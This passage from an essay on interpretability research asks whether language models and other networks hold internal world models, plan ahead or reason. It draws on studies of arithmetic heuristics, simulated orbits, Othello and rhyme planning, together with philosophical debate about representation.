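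One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made all those answers more likely. If a second neuron favoured even numbers and a third favoured numbers ending in 8, then 158 would get support from all three and could become the most likely answer, even though no single neuron had identified it. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following simple rules of this kind. They concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a general method.

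This looks a lot like association, because the neurons' contributions add up as associative strengths do in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But many of these neurons respond to patterns in both numbers at once.

The finding is good evidence that these models do not use the procedure children learn at school. It is weaker evidence about newer models, because these four answered without writing out any steps and were tested only on numbers encoded as single tokens. It also does not show that networks in general cannot learn exact methods, since Nanda's network learned one for modular addition.

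### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for internal models by teaching a trained network a new task from a few examples and examining how it generalised.

In Othello, for instance, they gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1 and showed the networks some of the labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal next moves. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that such networks represent the board, but it suggests that they may not rely on the board when they learn something new.

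The team also trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets accurately even in solar systems it had not encountered. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

force = G × (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²

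The network predicted the gravitational forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions and got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules for particular tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces part of this failure to the network's design. One problem was that the network received positions as separate tokens, so before training it had no information about which positions were close together. With a few general changes, transformers could learn a Newtonian model. A network given a long record of past positions learned a model like Johannes Kepler's, based on the shape of the orbit, while one given a short record learned a model based on forces.

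So the failure to find Newton's law does not show that a network has no model. Kepler's geometry is a good model of where a planet will go, but it does not describe forces, which Vafa and colleagues asked about.

### Planning a word ahead

The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from poetry. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature that represented "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers changed this feature, the final word and the words leading up to it changed. This resembles the outcome devaluation test that Lind's simulated raven would fail, because the steps changed as soon as the goal did.

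Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning. A model that only ever produces 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many steps ahead without planning. They require an internal representation of the future word that causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. If a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it writes "is", but it would have written "is" anyway.

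Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

They then altered the features that represented the planned word. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Making them five times as active helped in cases where the models had failed, but boosting random features did not. Switching off or boosting the planned word's features had little effect on "a", which the models chose by default.

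When Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed, so that the planned word "accountant" could affect the output only directly, its effect was much weaker. The planned word must therefore work largely through intermediate steps rather than through a simple link to "an". A deflationist could still call these steps a chain of associations. On the second view, the model would then be planning by association, though only a word or so ahead.

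Longer plans were rare in these models. The larger ones rhymed more than half of 985 couplets and often represented the rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports weaker signs of planning in small models than in large ones, both in rhyming and in answering questions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme was concentrated at the end of the first line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the signal at the line break was 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. Such probes show where the information is, but not whether the model uses it.

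These studies look for plans that a model does not write down, so a model that rarely plans a line of verse internally may still plan a long task in writing.

### Does behaviour have to come first?

Goldstein and Levinstein use evidence of this kind to argue that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that matches what it represents, and result from a process that selected it, such as evolution or training.

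Othello-GPT supports the first two conditions. The evidence cited for structure is an experiment in which GPT-3 was given colour codes for some shades of red and could then match names to codes for blue. GPT-3 had been trained only on text, so it seemed to represent how the colours were related before it was given the codes.

They do not conclude that language models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. A coding agent may pursue a goal through many steps, but the goal comes from a user's instructions and the agent often starts the next session with no memory of the last. Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change a model's behaviour.

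In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to identifying mental states by looking inside a model in this way. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. A probe that detects what a system treats as true could respond to both acceptance and belief. To tell them apart, we would have to see what the system does in other situations, such as when the evidence changes or more is at stake. A probe for truth might also detect what most experts believe, since the two usually coincide. One early probe of this kind failed when sentences contained "not".

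Friedman and Duede make the same point about rhyme. Claude could settle on "hat" as its final word while writing a line that would also suit "cat". One philosopher took this as a sign that the model was not committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, so the result is hard to interpret without seeing what the model does elsewhere.

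The model for this research comes from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Researchers found an important filtering mechanism in electric fish only after watching them hunt and then using electrical signals like those of real prey.

Friedman and Duede are right that nothing in an internal state itself identifies it as a belief or an intention. Their objection has less force against narrower claims. For example, our reason for saying that part of Othello-GPT's activity represents the board is that the network's moves change to suit an altered board, so this evidence is already partly behavioural. Friedman and Duede don't reject work on the insides of models, but they think behaviour in varied settings should guide it.

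An experimenter who can alter a network's activity may be able to tell apart two mechanisms that have produced the same behavior in every situation tested.

### What would count as planning or inference

A network that has learned the five symbols of the transitive inference test might choose B over D by reasoning from "B beats C" and "C beats D". If so, erasing its information about C should disrupt the choice. If the network only compares stored values for B and D, it doesn't use C when choosing, so it should still choose B. It would also still choose B if it compared remembered positions on a line. Still choosing B after the erasure would therefore be evidence against step-by-step inference, but not against the idea that the network had put the symbols in order.

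For planning, the experimenter would alter the outcome instead.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A representation of the outcome is active before the steps, and changing it changes the steps to suit | The choice depends only on stored values, and changing the outcome makes no difference until the system experiences the change |
| Inference | Changing a premise inside the system changes the conclusion to suit | The conclusion stays the same without the premise, or comes from rules that fit only familiar cases |

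One such result would support only a modest claim. The "rabbit" experiment is evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a line of verse, but it is not enough to show that the model can plan more generally. A system that can should also adjust its steps to goals and materials that were not in its training.

Failing to find such a representation is weaker evidence, because researchers may be looking for it in the wrong form. Someone who searched Othello-GPT only with a linear probe for black and white pieces would have missed its representation of the board, even though the network was using it.
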